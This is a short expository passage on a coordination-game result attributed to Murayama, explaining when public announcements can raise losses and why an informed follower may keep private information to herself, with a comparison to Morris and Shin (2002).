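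According to Murayama, this can't happen if everyone puts the same total weight on matching others, or if influence between each pair is mutual and equally strong. It can happen only if at least one person attracts a total weight above 1 from the people who want to match her. In an older and better-known result, Morris and Shin (2002) also found that public information can do harm, but their measure of welfare leaves out the losses from failing to coordinate, while Murayama's includes them. An exact announcement would help everybody in this example, since they could all choose the true value and lose nothing.

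The same conflict can lead people to keep useful information to themselves. Suppose there are only five followers, and one of them privately learns what the school would have announced. Using the information alone lowers her expected loss by 0.10. Sharing it raises her loss by 0.19 but lowers the group's total loss by 2.1. She therefore keeps quiet, even though there is no direct penalty for sharing.
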